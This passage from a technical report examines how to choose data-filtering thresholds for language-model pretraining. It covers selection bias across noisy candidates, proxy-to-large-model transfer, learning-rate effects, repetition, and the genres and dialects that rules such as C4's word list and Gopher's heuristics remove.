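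If deleting half the pages has half the effect, the variant should score midway between 42.12 and the score of the pool without the rule. For 42.93 to be the midpoint, that pool would have to score 43.74. Each of the three adopted rules would then have lowered the score by about a point when applied alone. That is hard to believe, because the three rules together raised the score by a point.

Of the variants in the table, "0.5 sampling" scored highest at one limit and lowest at another. The low score, 42.03, came with a limit of 40 characters, where it removed only 1.5% of the tokens. Keeping half of the pages might preserve useful variety while reducing poor text, but that doesn't obviously explain why it would do best at one limit and worst at the other.

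The order of the rows suggests a misprint, as noted above, but noise could also explain the gap. The two scores differ by 0.81 points, which is 2.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between two scores. For a pair chosen in advance, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But this pair was picked out afterwards, because it contains the highest score and almost the lowest. With 16 equally good filters, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.88 points.

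Either way, the team was right not to adopt the variant on this evidence, though a program that automatically picked the highest score would have adopted it. If both models are among those the team released, checking the score requires no new training and takes only a few minutes per model.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

A candidate can come first because it is good, because it was lucky, or both. The winner's score is therefore higher, on average, than the same filter would get in a new test. The size of the excess depends on how many candidates the developer tried. If they are all equally good, it is:

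| Candidates | Expected excess | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.14 points |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.26 points |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 0.36 points |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 0.44 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.56 points |

FineWeb's 16 scores have a mean of 42.55. The punctuation rule's score of 42.85 is 0.30 above the mean, and the highest score, 42.93, is 0.38 above it. If all 16 filters were equally good, this much noise would, on average, put the highest score further above the mean than that.

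If the filters do differ in quality, the excess is smaller. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the 16 scores is 0.060. If σ is 0.20, noise accounts for 0.040 of that, and the remaining 0.020, a third of the total, reflects real differences. The best estimate for each filter is then only about a third as far from the mean as its measured score. The punctuation rule's estimate falls from 42.85 to about 42.65, which is still the highest of the three adopted rules, but by a much smaller margin.

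The same correction applies to a developer who tries one rule at 16 thresholds. A finer grid makes it more likely that one threshold is close to the true optimum, but also more likely that one scores well by chance. Testing four well-separated thresholds with eight runs each would take as many runs as testing 16 with two each, and would halve the noise in every score.

### Remedies and their costs

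| Remedy | New training | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Publish both runs of each candidate | None | None |
| Score 32 saved models again with a less noisy metric | None | 20 |
| Repeat the winner and the pool without the rule, four new seeds each | 8 runs | 2,500 |
| Test the winner on another crawl, two runs with the rule and two without | 4 runs | 1,200 |
| Confirm it at 350 billion tokens, two runs with the rule and two without | 4 long runs | 15,500 |

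Rerunning the winning threshold with new seeds removes the selection bias, provided the developer leaves the original scores out of the new average. Averaging two old runs with four new ones would keep a third of the bias. The pool without the rule also needs new runs, because the gain is the difference between two noisy scores. With four runs each, that difference has a standard error of 0.25 points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of half a point or more.

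A test on another crawl also provides fresh runs, but it needs its own comparison without the rule because crawls differ in quality.

Using the same seeds for both versions may reduce the noise without extra runs. In the synthetic pre-pretraining experiment, the baseline varied by 0.5 points between seeds, but the gains over the baseline with the same seed were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Three seeds are not many, and a filter changes which text the model sees, so a threshold test may benefit less.

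Another cheap option is to replace accuracy with a score based on likelihood. Accuracy records only whether the correct answer came out on top. A likelihood score records how much probability the model gave it, so small improvements count even when the top answer stays the same. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. To compare metrics, they divided the largest gap between models trained on 25 different datasets by the noise between checkpoints. Higher ratios are better. FineWeb's eight benchmarks did as follows on models with about 1 billion parameters:

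| Benchmark | Ratio with accuracy | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC (harder part) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| CommonSense QA | 5.5 | 41.9 |
| SIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| OpenBook QA | 2.1 | 24.2 |

Seven of the eight improve, most of them greatly. But likelihood can measure something other than ability. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the answer options, wrong ones included, worked about as well for comparing datasets as the probability of the correct one. They suggest this total may reflect how much text from the benchmark's subject area the model has read. A filter could therefore improve the likelihood score by keeping more text that resembles the test. It makes sense to choose a threshold by likelihood and then check that accuracy hasn't fallen.

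Averaging the scores of a run's last few checkpoints also requires no extra training if the developer has saved those checkpoints. It smooths the fluctuations within a run but can't remove the effect of the random seed, which all of the run's checkpoints share.

### Fixing the choice rule in advance

A developer who sees the scores before deciding how to choose between candidates can find a reason to prefer almost any of them. FineWeb's team weighed scores against removal rates but didn't publish a formula for doing so. That leaves room for good judgement, but outsiders can't tell whether the team would have chosen different filters if chance had favoured other candidates. Developers can write down their rule for choosing before training, which takes almost no effort.

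One sensible rule is to choose the candidate that removes the least text among those within one standard error of the best score. The standard error of a difference between two FineWeb candidates is 0.35 points. Leaving aside the doubtful 42.93, the best score is 42.85, and 11 candidates reach at least 42.50. The mildest of these requires an average of seven words per line and removes 2.3% of the tokens, compared with 10.1% for the punctuation rule. Because this rule alone would favour filters that do nothing, the developer would then repeat the chosen candidate with new seeds and adopt it only if it clearly beats the pool without it.

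It is possible to be too cautious about noise, because choosing the wrong threshold loses little accuracy when the candidates are nearly equal. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) added random errors to nine published tables of results to measure how much a developer loses by trusting an imperfect evaluation. Each time the errors halved, the average loss fell by a factor of 3.2. Halving the noise in a filter test takes four times as many runs, and once the remaining loss is a few hundredths of a point, more runs are not worth the money. The text that an unnecessarily strict filter deletes is often a more important loss than those few hundredths.

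The plan should also include tests with known answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method from another area of model testing that uses a comparison with no true effect, others with a known effect, and limits set in advance for what counts as equal. For a filter, the no-effect comparison could be two sets of runs on identically filtered text, and a known-effect comparison could be raw text against text cleaned with all of Gopher's rules. If the test can't detect the benefit of the full Gopher set, it can't distinguish a threshold of 0.12 from one of 0.08.

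The limits for calling two thresholds equal matter because failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are equally good. With two runs per version, if the measured gap is zero, the true gap could still be 0.7 points in either direction.

Repeating runs with new seeds won't show whether a result depends on the training settings. Wang and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on the DCLM dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using three seeds each. The original dataset gave lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate. A developer who tested only one of these rates could have run many more seeds and only grown more confident in a result that a small change in the rate would reverse.

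## Judging whether the choice holds for a larger model

A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 41 times as many parameters as FineWeb's proxy models and more than 500 times as much training text. Repeating the proxy runs with extra seeds can show which threshold is better for the proxy, but not whether the larger model would benefit from the same one.

Several teams have trained models of different sizes on the same datasets to see whether the datasets rank in the same order at each size. Their results are encouraging for choosing between whole datasets, but much less so for choosing between thresholds.

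### Rankings that carried over

DataComp-LM lets researchers compete at several model sizes, so Li and colleagues needed to know whether results from small models predict results from larger ones. They compared ten ways of preparing data at three small scales and again with 6.9-billion-parameter models, which take about 3,700 GPU-hours each to train.

| Parameters in the small model | Training tokens | GPU-hours per run | Correlation with the 6.9-billion scores | Pairs in the right order, if scores are bell-shaped |
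|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.838 | 82% |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.956 | 91% |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.982 | 94% |

The last column gives the expected share of pairs that the small models rank correctly, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. FineWeb's proxies are closest to the middle row.

The paper describes these figures as rank correlations but reports Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Pearson's r can be high because one or two methods are far better or worse than the others, even if the rest are in the wrong order. With only ten methods, the 95% interval around 0.838 is also wide, running from about 0.44 to 0.96.

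Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of their 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better with small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, where they averaged results over three seeds. They call the share of pairs for which this held "decision accuracy". Guessing would give 50%.

Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, close to DataComp-LM's result for its smallest models. But the larger models were only about seven times the size, and every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

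In DataDecide, some benchmarks needed much larger proxies than others. ARC's easier questions gave reliable rankings with roughly 100,000 times less computation than the full-size runs, while HellaSwag was of little use until the models passed a certain size. FineWeb relied on HellaSwag to choose among C4's rules. Its proxies used a little under half as much computation as DataDecide's largest models, so they were probably big enough, but a developer with much smaller proxies should be wary of relying on HellaSwag.

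### Why neighbouring thresholds are harder

The datasets in these comparisons differed a lot. Magnusson and colleagues included C4, RefinedWeb, versions of Dolma without code or Reddit, and the output of several classifier filters at different cut-offs. Tests on a small model can easily show that one of these is much better than another, but two versions of a crawl filtered with punctuation thresholds of 0.08 and 0.12 share nearly all their text.

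A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The seven DataComp-LM scores given above for 6.9-billion-parameter models run from 34.2 to 41.0, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the ten methods had a similar spread, a correlation of 0.956 would leave a typical prediction error of 2.6 × √(1 − 0.956²), or about 0.76 points. The chance of ranking two datasets correctly then depends on the gap that the small models predict:

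| Predicted gap at 6.9 billion parameters | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 5 points | over 99.9% |
| 2 points | 97% |
| 1 point | 82% |
| 0.5 points | 68% |
| 0.1 points | 54% |

The same correlation of 0.956 applies to every row. At that correlation, a five-point gap is almost certain to hold for a larger model, but a 0.1-point gap is only slightly more likely to hold than not.

The table's estimates may be too pessimistic for thresholds because they assume the two prediction errors are independent. Part of the error comes from text that large and small models use differently. Two nearly identical datasets contain nearly the same amount of such text, so this part mostly cancels when they are compared. Noise from seeds remains, and for neighbouring thresholds it can easily exceed the real difference.

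Magnusson and colleagues similarly explain that a benchmark predicts better when the datasets' scores are far apart compared with the variation between runs. Datasets whose thresholds differ only slightly have closer scores, but the variation between runs stays the same.

Viola reanalysed these results to see how much a developer could lose by choosing the dataset that came first at a small scale. A proxy that ranked the worst of the 25 datasets first and the others correctly would get only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%. None of the 13 smaller sizes exceeded 89%. That ranking is a worst case and doesn't show how often such errors occur. In the actual results, the dataset ranked first was within one point of the best for only four of the 13 sizes.

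### A learning rate that reverses a threshold test

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about thresholds. Their ranking of two DataComp-LM datasets reversed when they raised the learning rate slightly. Their appendix shows that the datasets differ only in six of Gopher's repetition limits, although they call the second dataset more strictly deduplicated. The six limits apply to duplicated runs of five to ten words, and the stricter version lowers each by seven percentage points, to between 3% and 8%.

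The experiment therefore tests heuristic thresholds, and is one of the few to change Gopher's own thresholds. FineWeb's candidates included a similar but milder change, with limits from 10% down to 5%. Wang and colleagues compared two learning rates, both typical for a model of that size.

They explain the reversal by looking at a single training update. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training text (how the loss changes as each parameter changes), and v the gradient on the validation text used to judge the model. H is a matrix that describes how the validation gradient itself changes as the parameters move. One update changes the validation loss by approximately

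−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how much an update that helps with the training text also helps with the validation text. The second corrects for curvature, because the update may overshoot. At a low learning rate the first term dominates, since η² is much smaller than η. At a higher rate the second term can decide which dataset looks better.

Suppose dataset A has an alignment (v · g) of 1.0 and a curvature term (gᵀHg) of 6, while B has 0.9 and 2. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0097 for A and 0.0089 for B, so A is better. With η = 0.1, it falls by 0.07 for A and 0.08 for B, so B is better. The order changes at η = 0.05.

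The formula explains how a reversal can happen but doesn't predict when one will, because a real training run has thousands of updates. It does suggest that even closely matched datasets can reverse order. The order changes at a learning rate equal to twice the difference in alignment divided by the difference in curvature. When two thresholds are close together, both differences are small, but their ratio can take any value.

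Filter strictness can also affect the best learning rate. Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures of pages that a Wikipedia-based perplexity filter rated highly or moderately and pages it rated poorly. Mixtures with more of the better-rated pages needed higher learning rates. At one high rate, a mixture with 70% better-rated pages looked best, but after tuning the learning rate, the mixture with 50% had the lowest loss.

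Li and colleagues concluded, more reassuringly, that improvements from better data are largely independent of the training settings. Both findings can be right, because a change of learning rate can reverse a tiny advantage without reversing one of several points. Penedo and colleagues list a single learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, for FineWeb's tests, so the ranking of their closely matched candidates may depend on it.

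### Training the proxy at a very low learning rate

Wang and colleagues argue that the test should identify the dataset that gives the best large model when training settings are tuned for each dataset. Developers normally tune a large model before the final run, so this is closer to practice than comparing large models with fixed settings, as Magnusson and colleagues did.

Tuning every proxy model separately would take a lot of compute. Instead, Wang and colleagues propose training all proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual and ranking the datasets by validation loss. The first term of the formula then dominates, and they found this term ranks datasets much the same way in small and large models. They also proved a version of the claim for a simple neural network with random, fixed features.

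They tested the method on 23 datasets:

- ten mixtures from The Pile,
- C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline,
- six mixtures of better and worse pages from RedPajama-V2,
- four versions of DCLM-Baseline with stricter repetition limits.

The proxy models had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the tuned target models had up to 1 billion. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75. At rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. The lower rates also reduced the variation between seeds.

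The paper gives two different rates for its main result, a rank correlation above 0.95 between 125-million- and 1-billion-parameter models. The rate is 10⁻⁵ in the introduction but 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the chart for the same comparison. The recommended range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, so either is reasonable. A cautious tester could try both and check that the results agree.

Even 0.95 doesn't show that the method ranks thresholds correctly. DCLM-Baseline and its four stricter versions form only ten of the 253 pairs. Suppose these five datasets occupied neighbouring places in the ranking and the proxies put them in exactly the reverse order. The rank correlation would be

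1 − 6 × (4² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 4²) / (23 × (23² − 1)) = 0.98

if the other 18 datasets were in the right places. All ten comparisons between thresholds could be wrong without lowering the overall figure below the reported level.

Another practical drawback is that a model trained at a very low learning rate learns slowly, so its benchmark answers may be close to guesses. That is a good reason to rank filters by loss, but loss and benchmark accuracy can favour different filters. The low rate is therefore most useful for checking a threshold that already did well in an ordinary test.

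### When unfiltered text wins

A change in learning rate could favour either a strict or a lenient threshold. The longer training of larger models seems to favour lenient thresholds. Mohri and colleagues considered the most lenient case, asking whether large models need filters at all.

They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. One used only Gopher's repetition rule, which left about 300 million tokens, and another used only its stop-word rule, which left about 340 million. A third kept only English pages, and the other two followed the RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline pipelines. They trained models of several sizes on each version, from short runs to many passes over the same text. They then measured the average loss on three datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts.

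In short runs, the filtered versions did better. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually overtook all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner in larger models. In the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking any of the four milder filters, even after 100 billion tokens. A developer who tested only that model would have concluded that the filters were worth keeping, and repeating the test with more seeds would have led to the same conclusion.

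The unfiltered text did best even though C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered, which should have favoured clean training data. Gopher's repetition rule did particularly badly on its own, with at least two of the other versions giving a lower loss at every computing budget.

The change has two likely causes, and the first is repetition. The RefinedWeb-style filters left 13% of the sample, or about 87 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens had to repeat that text about 115 times. A run of the same length on the unfiltered text repeated it only 15 times. A model learns less from each repetition, so it eventually learns more from poor text that it has seen less often.

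The size of the model also matters. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, while a large one can apparently learn it separately from everything else. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding pages with their words in random order. These pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse. But a 330-million-parameter model trained for more than about 11 billion tokens did better with most amounts of them than with none, presumably because it could still learn from them which words occur together.

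A small single-pass test does not show either effect. The test never runs out of text, so deleting a page doesn't make the model repeat other text, as it would in a long run on limited data.

RefinedWeb's results suggest the same, since its filtering stage helped the 3-billion-parameter model only half as much as the 1-billion-parameter one. However, the differences are small enough that the drop could be noise.

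### How far away the crossing point is

For current models and the whole web, the crossing point is still distant. Mohri and colleagues estimated it by repeating the comparison with RefinedWeb's filters on larger samples. A 1-billion-parameter model needed the following amount of training on unfiltered text to beat the best result that any amount of training on filtered text could give:

| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Tokens read |
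|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion |

The number of passes needed to reach the crossing point grows with the sample size, and a model that is too small may have no crossing point on a large sample. An 80-million-parameter model had one on the smallest sample but not on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes to reach it.

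From these trends, the team estimated how much training compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text on the full DataComp-LM pool of 240 trillion tokens. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other four passes over the pool. Both came to about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the paper's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs so far. Their agreement provides only limited support, because the two assumptions describe very different models. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes, and the second over 170 trillion parameters. The pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments.

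Other limits affect how much the result says about thresholds:

- The starting text was raw Common Crawl in many languages, and applying a stop-word rule to that is very different from moving a punctuation threshold on clean English text.
- The team compared each rule with no rule and did not try looser versions of Gopher's limits. Even if the existing limits are too strict for a large model, a milder limit might still beat having none.
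- A small random sample contains few copies of the same page. The full pool contains many more, so its unfiltered text would be less varied than the experiments suggest.
- The main measure was loss. Scores on three benchmarks showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier.

The authors expect filtering to remain important when computation is limited. Their result is good evidence of which way the best threshold moves as training grows, but weak evidence for removing filters now.

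### Matching strictness to the length of training

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested the idea that filter strictness should depend on training computation, using models that learn to match images with captions. The researchers started with 128 million image-caption pairs and trained models on between 32 million and 640 million examples, repeating data where necessary.

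A popular filter that keeps the best 10% of pairs beat unfiltered data by 7.5 points when models trained on 128 million examples. Beyond about 450 million examples, when the models had trained on each filtered pair about 35 times, unfiltered data did better. Among the filters, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best in the shortest runs and keeping 40% worked worst, but the order reversed in the longest runs.

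Goyal and colleagues modelled the falling value of repeated data with a half-life τ. If an example has usefulness b the first time, its usefulness after k earlier showings is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Suppose good text is worth 1.0 the first time the model sees it, mediocre text is worth 0.4, and τ is 4. The good text is worth 0.42 on its sixth showing and 0.35 on its seventh, which is less than mediocre text the model has not yet seen. A filter is therefore too strict if it deletes so much mediocre text that the model has to see the good text a seventh time.

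Language models usually repeat their data far less than these image models do. A developer can estimate the number of passes from the planned training length D, the pool size P and the removal rate r:

passes = D / (P × (1 − r))

Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work which found that repeated text loses much of its value after about four passes. With a pool of 20 trillion tokens and a planned run of 30 trillion, filters could remove up to 62% of the pool before training needed more than four passes. FineWeb's three new rules, which removed 22%, would leave a comfortable margin. With a pool of 50 billion tokens and a run of 150 billion, the limit would be 25%, so the same rules would use up nearly all of it. Text removed by a later classifier filter also counts towards the limit, and such a filter often removes far more than the heuristic rules.

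### Copies that a small sample can't contain

Small samples create another problem for rules that mainly remove copied text. Penedo and colleagues illustrated it by simulating an extreme case with 100 identical crawls of 200 billion tokens each, so that every page appears 100 times in a pool of 20 trillion tokens. They drew random samples of different sizes and counted the copies.

In a sample of 1 billion tokens, nearly every page was unique. In a sample of 1 trillion, most pages appeared several times, some of them up to 16 times. The following figures come from the same set-up, using the chance that at least one of a page's other 99 copies is also in the sample:

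| Tokens in the sample | Pages with at least one copy in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% |
| 28 billion | 13% |
| 100 billion | 39% |
| 350 billion | 83% |
| 1 trillion | 99% |

A training sample of 28 billion tokens would contain few repeated documents, even though almost every document in the pool is a copy of another. The FineWeb team therefore used training runs of 350 billion tokens to judge deduplication. The Gopher team's 5-gigabyte samples were also too small to contain many repeats.

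Most heuristic thresholds depend on the text within a page, which sampling whole pages does not change. But a rule can also catch material that thousands of sites share, such as cookie notices or standard shop pages. In a small test, each of these pages looks like new text, so removing them may appear to bring little benefit. In a long run on the full pool, the model would train on the same notice thousands of times. A small test can therefore make a strict threshold for such a rule look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the bias from ignoring repetition. A developer can reduce this problem by deduplicating the whole pool before sampling.

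### Testing at two or more scales

Since a single scale can't show whether the best threshold changes with model size, the most useful check is to repeat the test at another scale. The candidates should be far apart in removal rate, because the aim is to find a trend rather than to separate close neighbours. An invented example for the punctuation threshold, with each score given as a gain over the pool without the rule, might look like this:

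| Threshold | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| 0.12 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| 0.30 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.60 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

A developer who tested only the smallest model would choose 0.30. At 1.4 billion parameters, 0.30 only ties with 0.12, and 0.12 is ahead at 2.8 billion. The trend suggests that a much larger model might do best with 0.12 or a milder threshold.

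The easiest way to check such a trend is to compare the strictest and mildest thresholds. At the smallest scale, 0.60 is half a point ahead of 0.05, and at the largest it is 1.2 points behind, a change of 1.7 points. With eight runs per version at the smallest scale, two at the largest, and noise of 0.35 points per run, the standard error of that change is about 0.4 points. These runs would be enough to show the trend clearly, but not to rank 0.12 and 0.05 at the largest scale.

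Based on DataComp-LM's training times, this plan would take about 13,000 GPU-hours for the four thresholds and the pool without the rule, which is less than four training runs at 6.9 billion parameters would take. Leaving out the largest scale would cut the total to about 6,000 GPU-hours, but a trend across only two sizes is easier to misread.

Calculating an exact threshold for the final model from such a trend would be unwise. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating results from several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking the datasets at one size. They also saw the datasets' curves cross often, though they couldn't always tell a real crossing from noise. The trend is more useful as a warning. If the best threshold stays the same across the scales, the developer can be more confident in it, and if it keeps moving towards milder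 values, the final choice should be at the mild end of the range.

If the final run will repeat its data, the proxy runs should repeat theirs to the same degree. Suppose the final run is 30 trillion tokens and the unfiltered pool is 20 trillion, a ratio of 1.5. A proxy run of 28 billion tokens should then start from a random sample of about 19 billion unfiltered tokens. The developer applies each threshold to that sample and repeats whatever is left until the run is complete, so a stricter filter causes more repetition, as it would at full size.

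This version of the test can overcorrect, because shrinking the pool may make mild filters look too good. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered text won after fewer passes on small samples than on large ones. An ordinary single-pass test has the opposite fault of making mild filters look too bad. A threshold that does well in both tests is a safer choice than the winner of either. A final pair of runs at a different learning rate would show whether that threshold's advantage depends on the learning rate.

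## Looking for losses the benchmarks do not measure

Extra seeds, a second crawl and a larger proxy model make an aggregate score more reliable, but they don't change what the benchmarks measure. A rule could delete most of the recipes, song lyrics or dialect writing in a pool and still pass every check described so far. To find such a loss, a developer has to look at the deleted text or test the model on text of the same kind.

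### Why the average can miss a loss

None of FineWeb's eight benchmarks tests poetry writing, so a model could lose all its skill at verse and keep the same score. More runs wouldn't reveal the loss, because the true effect on the score is zero. Detecting the loss of an ability that no benchmark covers requires a new measurement.

Sometimes a benchmark covers the ability, but averaging it with the others makes the loss hard to detect. A 2-point drop on one of eight benchmarks lowers the mean by only 0.25 points. With one point of noise per benchmark and two runs per version, as before, the drop is twice the noise on that benchmark but only 0.7 times the noise on the mean.

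Reading the eight scores separately requires no extra runs, but it produces false alarms. Testing 16 candidates against the unfiltered pool on eight benchmarks gives 128 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about three drops of that size. The developer should repeat the suspicious runs with new seeds before treating the drops as real.

The same dilution happens inside a benchmark. If 3% of MMLU's questions concerned one profession and accuracy on them fell by 20 points, the MMLU score would fall by 0.6 points and the mean across benchmarks by less than 0.08.

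The proxy model may also be too small, or trained on too little data, to learn an ability at all. A small model trained on 28 billion tokens of web text, for example, can't program. If a rule deletes programming pages, the proxies trained with and without the rule both fail a coding test, and the difference appears only in the final model, when changing the data is very expensive. To detect the loss earlier, the developer needs a larger test model or a measure such as perplexity on program code, which can change in a small model long before the model can write programs.

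### A genre that loses four fifths of its pages

Suppose recipes make up 0.5% of a pool of 20 trillion tokens, and a punctuation rule removes 10% of the pool but 80% of the recipes. These invented figures assume recipe pages are of average length.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe text in the pool | 100 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Recipes as a share of the pool | 0.50% | 0.11% |
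| Recipe text in a proxy run of 28 billion tokens | 140 million tokens | 31 million tokens |

If one benchmark question in 200 depends on something models learn from recipes, and accuracy on those questions falls by 10 points, the aggregate score falls by 0.05 points. With the noise estimated earlier, detecting a change that small would take about 770 runs per version, or some 480,000 GPU-hours, which is six times the total for all of FineWeb's experiments.

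Even those runs would show only the rule's net effect. Recipes make up 4% of the text that this rule deletes. If the rest is mostly menus and keyword lists, replacing it with ordinary pages might add half a point, while losing the recipes takes away 0.05. The developer would then see a gain of 0.45 points and adopt the rule.

The histograms that FineWeb's developers used to propose thresholds do not reveal these losses either, because a genre that makes up one page in 200 hardly changes the height of any bar.

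A developer can use a high removal rate, like the 80% for recipes, to decide where to look for losses, but it doesn't prove that the model will perform worse. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the model would train on 17 billion tokens of recipes instead of 75 billion, and 17 billion may be enough.

### Code, books and technical documentation

Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb probably contains little code, but they don't name the filtering steps responsible. C4's curly-bracket rule is an obvious candidate, since many programming languages use curly brackets. Penedo and colleagues also suggest adding Wikipedia from a specialised source, because the articles in FineWeb may have lost some of their formatting. None of this affected the choice of filters, because the eight benchmarks don't test programming.

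Penedo and colleagues, who developed RefinedWeb, caught a similar problem before it did any damage. They changed two rules, one on line length and one on the ratio of certain characters, to protect The Pile's books and code. Code has short lines and many symbols, and the lines of a digitised book can be unusually long or short, so both differ from normal web pages on these measures.

Because The Pile consists of named parts, the team could easily see if filtering removed one of them, such as the books component. Common Crawl has no such labels, so the original thresholds could delete book-like and code-like pages from it without anyone noticing.

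Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied online conflict over AI in *Anti-AI in the Wild* and used real technical documentation as a control. They ran 2,000 documents from seven open-source software projects through reconstructions of several cleaning pipelines. The FineWeb reconstruction kept 0.3% of them, or about six documents, while the C4 reconstruction kept about half.

Documentation is full of headings, commands and short list items with no full stop. C4's punctuation rule removes those lines and can keep the rest of the page, while FineWeb's rules delete the whole page. That probably explains part of the difference, but the figures are for complete pipelines, so they don't show which rule is responsible. Seven projects are also a small sample, and the team matched the documents' lengths to other text in the study. Still, 0.3% is so low that anyone who wants a model to help with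 software should check what FineWeb's rules do to their own documentation pages.

### What one listed word can remove

C4's obscenity rule has a threshold of one, so it removes any page that contains a listed word. The list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues built C4 with and without the rule and studied the difference.

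The rule removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages it kept, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge's team sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. RefinedWeb's developers also found that word rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages, and they looked for suspicious words in web addresses instead.

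The rule was more likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was the kind of page the rule targets, but several pages were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

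The rule also deleted pages in some dialects far more often than in others. A model trained on tweets from known locations labelled each page by the variety of English it most resembled. The rule deleted 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned.

The dialect labels may be unreliable. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the same variety) to read C4 pages that this model had labelled as such. The readers found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% rate therefore covers a mix of dialect and other text, and the rate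 for real dialect writing could be higher or lower.

Deas and colleagues also counted labelled pages in a dozen finished datasets. These made up 0.12% of pages in RefinedWeb and 0.03% in FineWeb. Both datasets come from Common Crawl and use Gopher's rules, but FineWeb adds most of C4's rules and three of its own. Song lyrics may account for part of the gap. About 12% of the labelled pages in C4 share long runs of text with hip-hop lyrics. A lyric typically has short lines, few full stops and a repeated chorus, so it could fail any of FineWeb's own three rules.

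That explanation is untested. The two datasets cover different crawls and were deduplicated differently. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, all of them learned, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The Gopher team chose hand-written rules partly to avoid this risk, but there is no comparable test of how their rules treat dialect.

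### Whose pages Gopher's rules remove

There is better evidence on how Gopher's rules affect different topics, occupations and regions. Web pages rarely come with information about their authors, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to infer the site's topic, its country and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then applied Gopher's rules to a random page from each site. About 28% of these pages failed.

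| Topic of the site | Pages removed | Failed on length | Failed on repetition | Failed on stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 47% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Online shops | 40% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| Art and galleries | 35% | 28% | 16% | 13% |
| Food and cooking | 32% | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| Travel | 22% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Personal blogs | 19% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Law firms | 19% | 13% | 9% | 5% |

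A page can fail several rules, so the last three columns can add up to more than the total.

Occupations followed a similar pattern. The rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 38% from illustrators', but only 16% from counsellors'. People in visual trades publish pictures with short captions, and many of their pages don't reach Gopher's minimum of 50 words. When the team read pages from heavily filtered topics, they found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied images.

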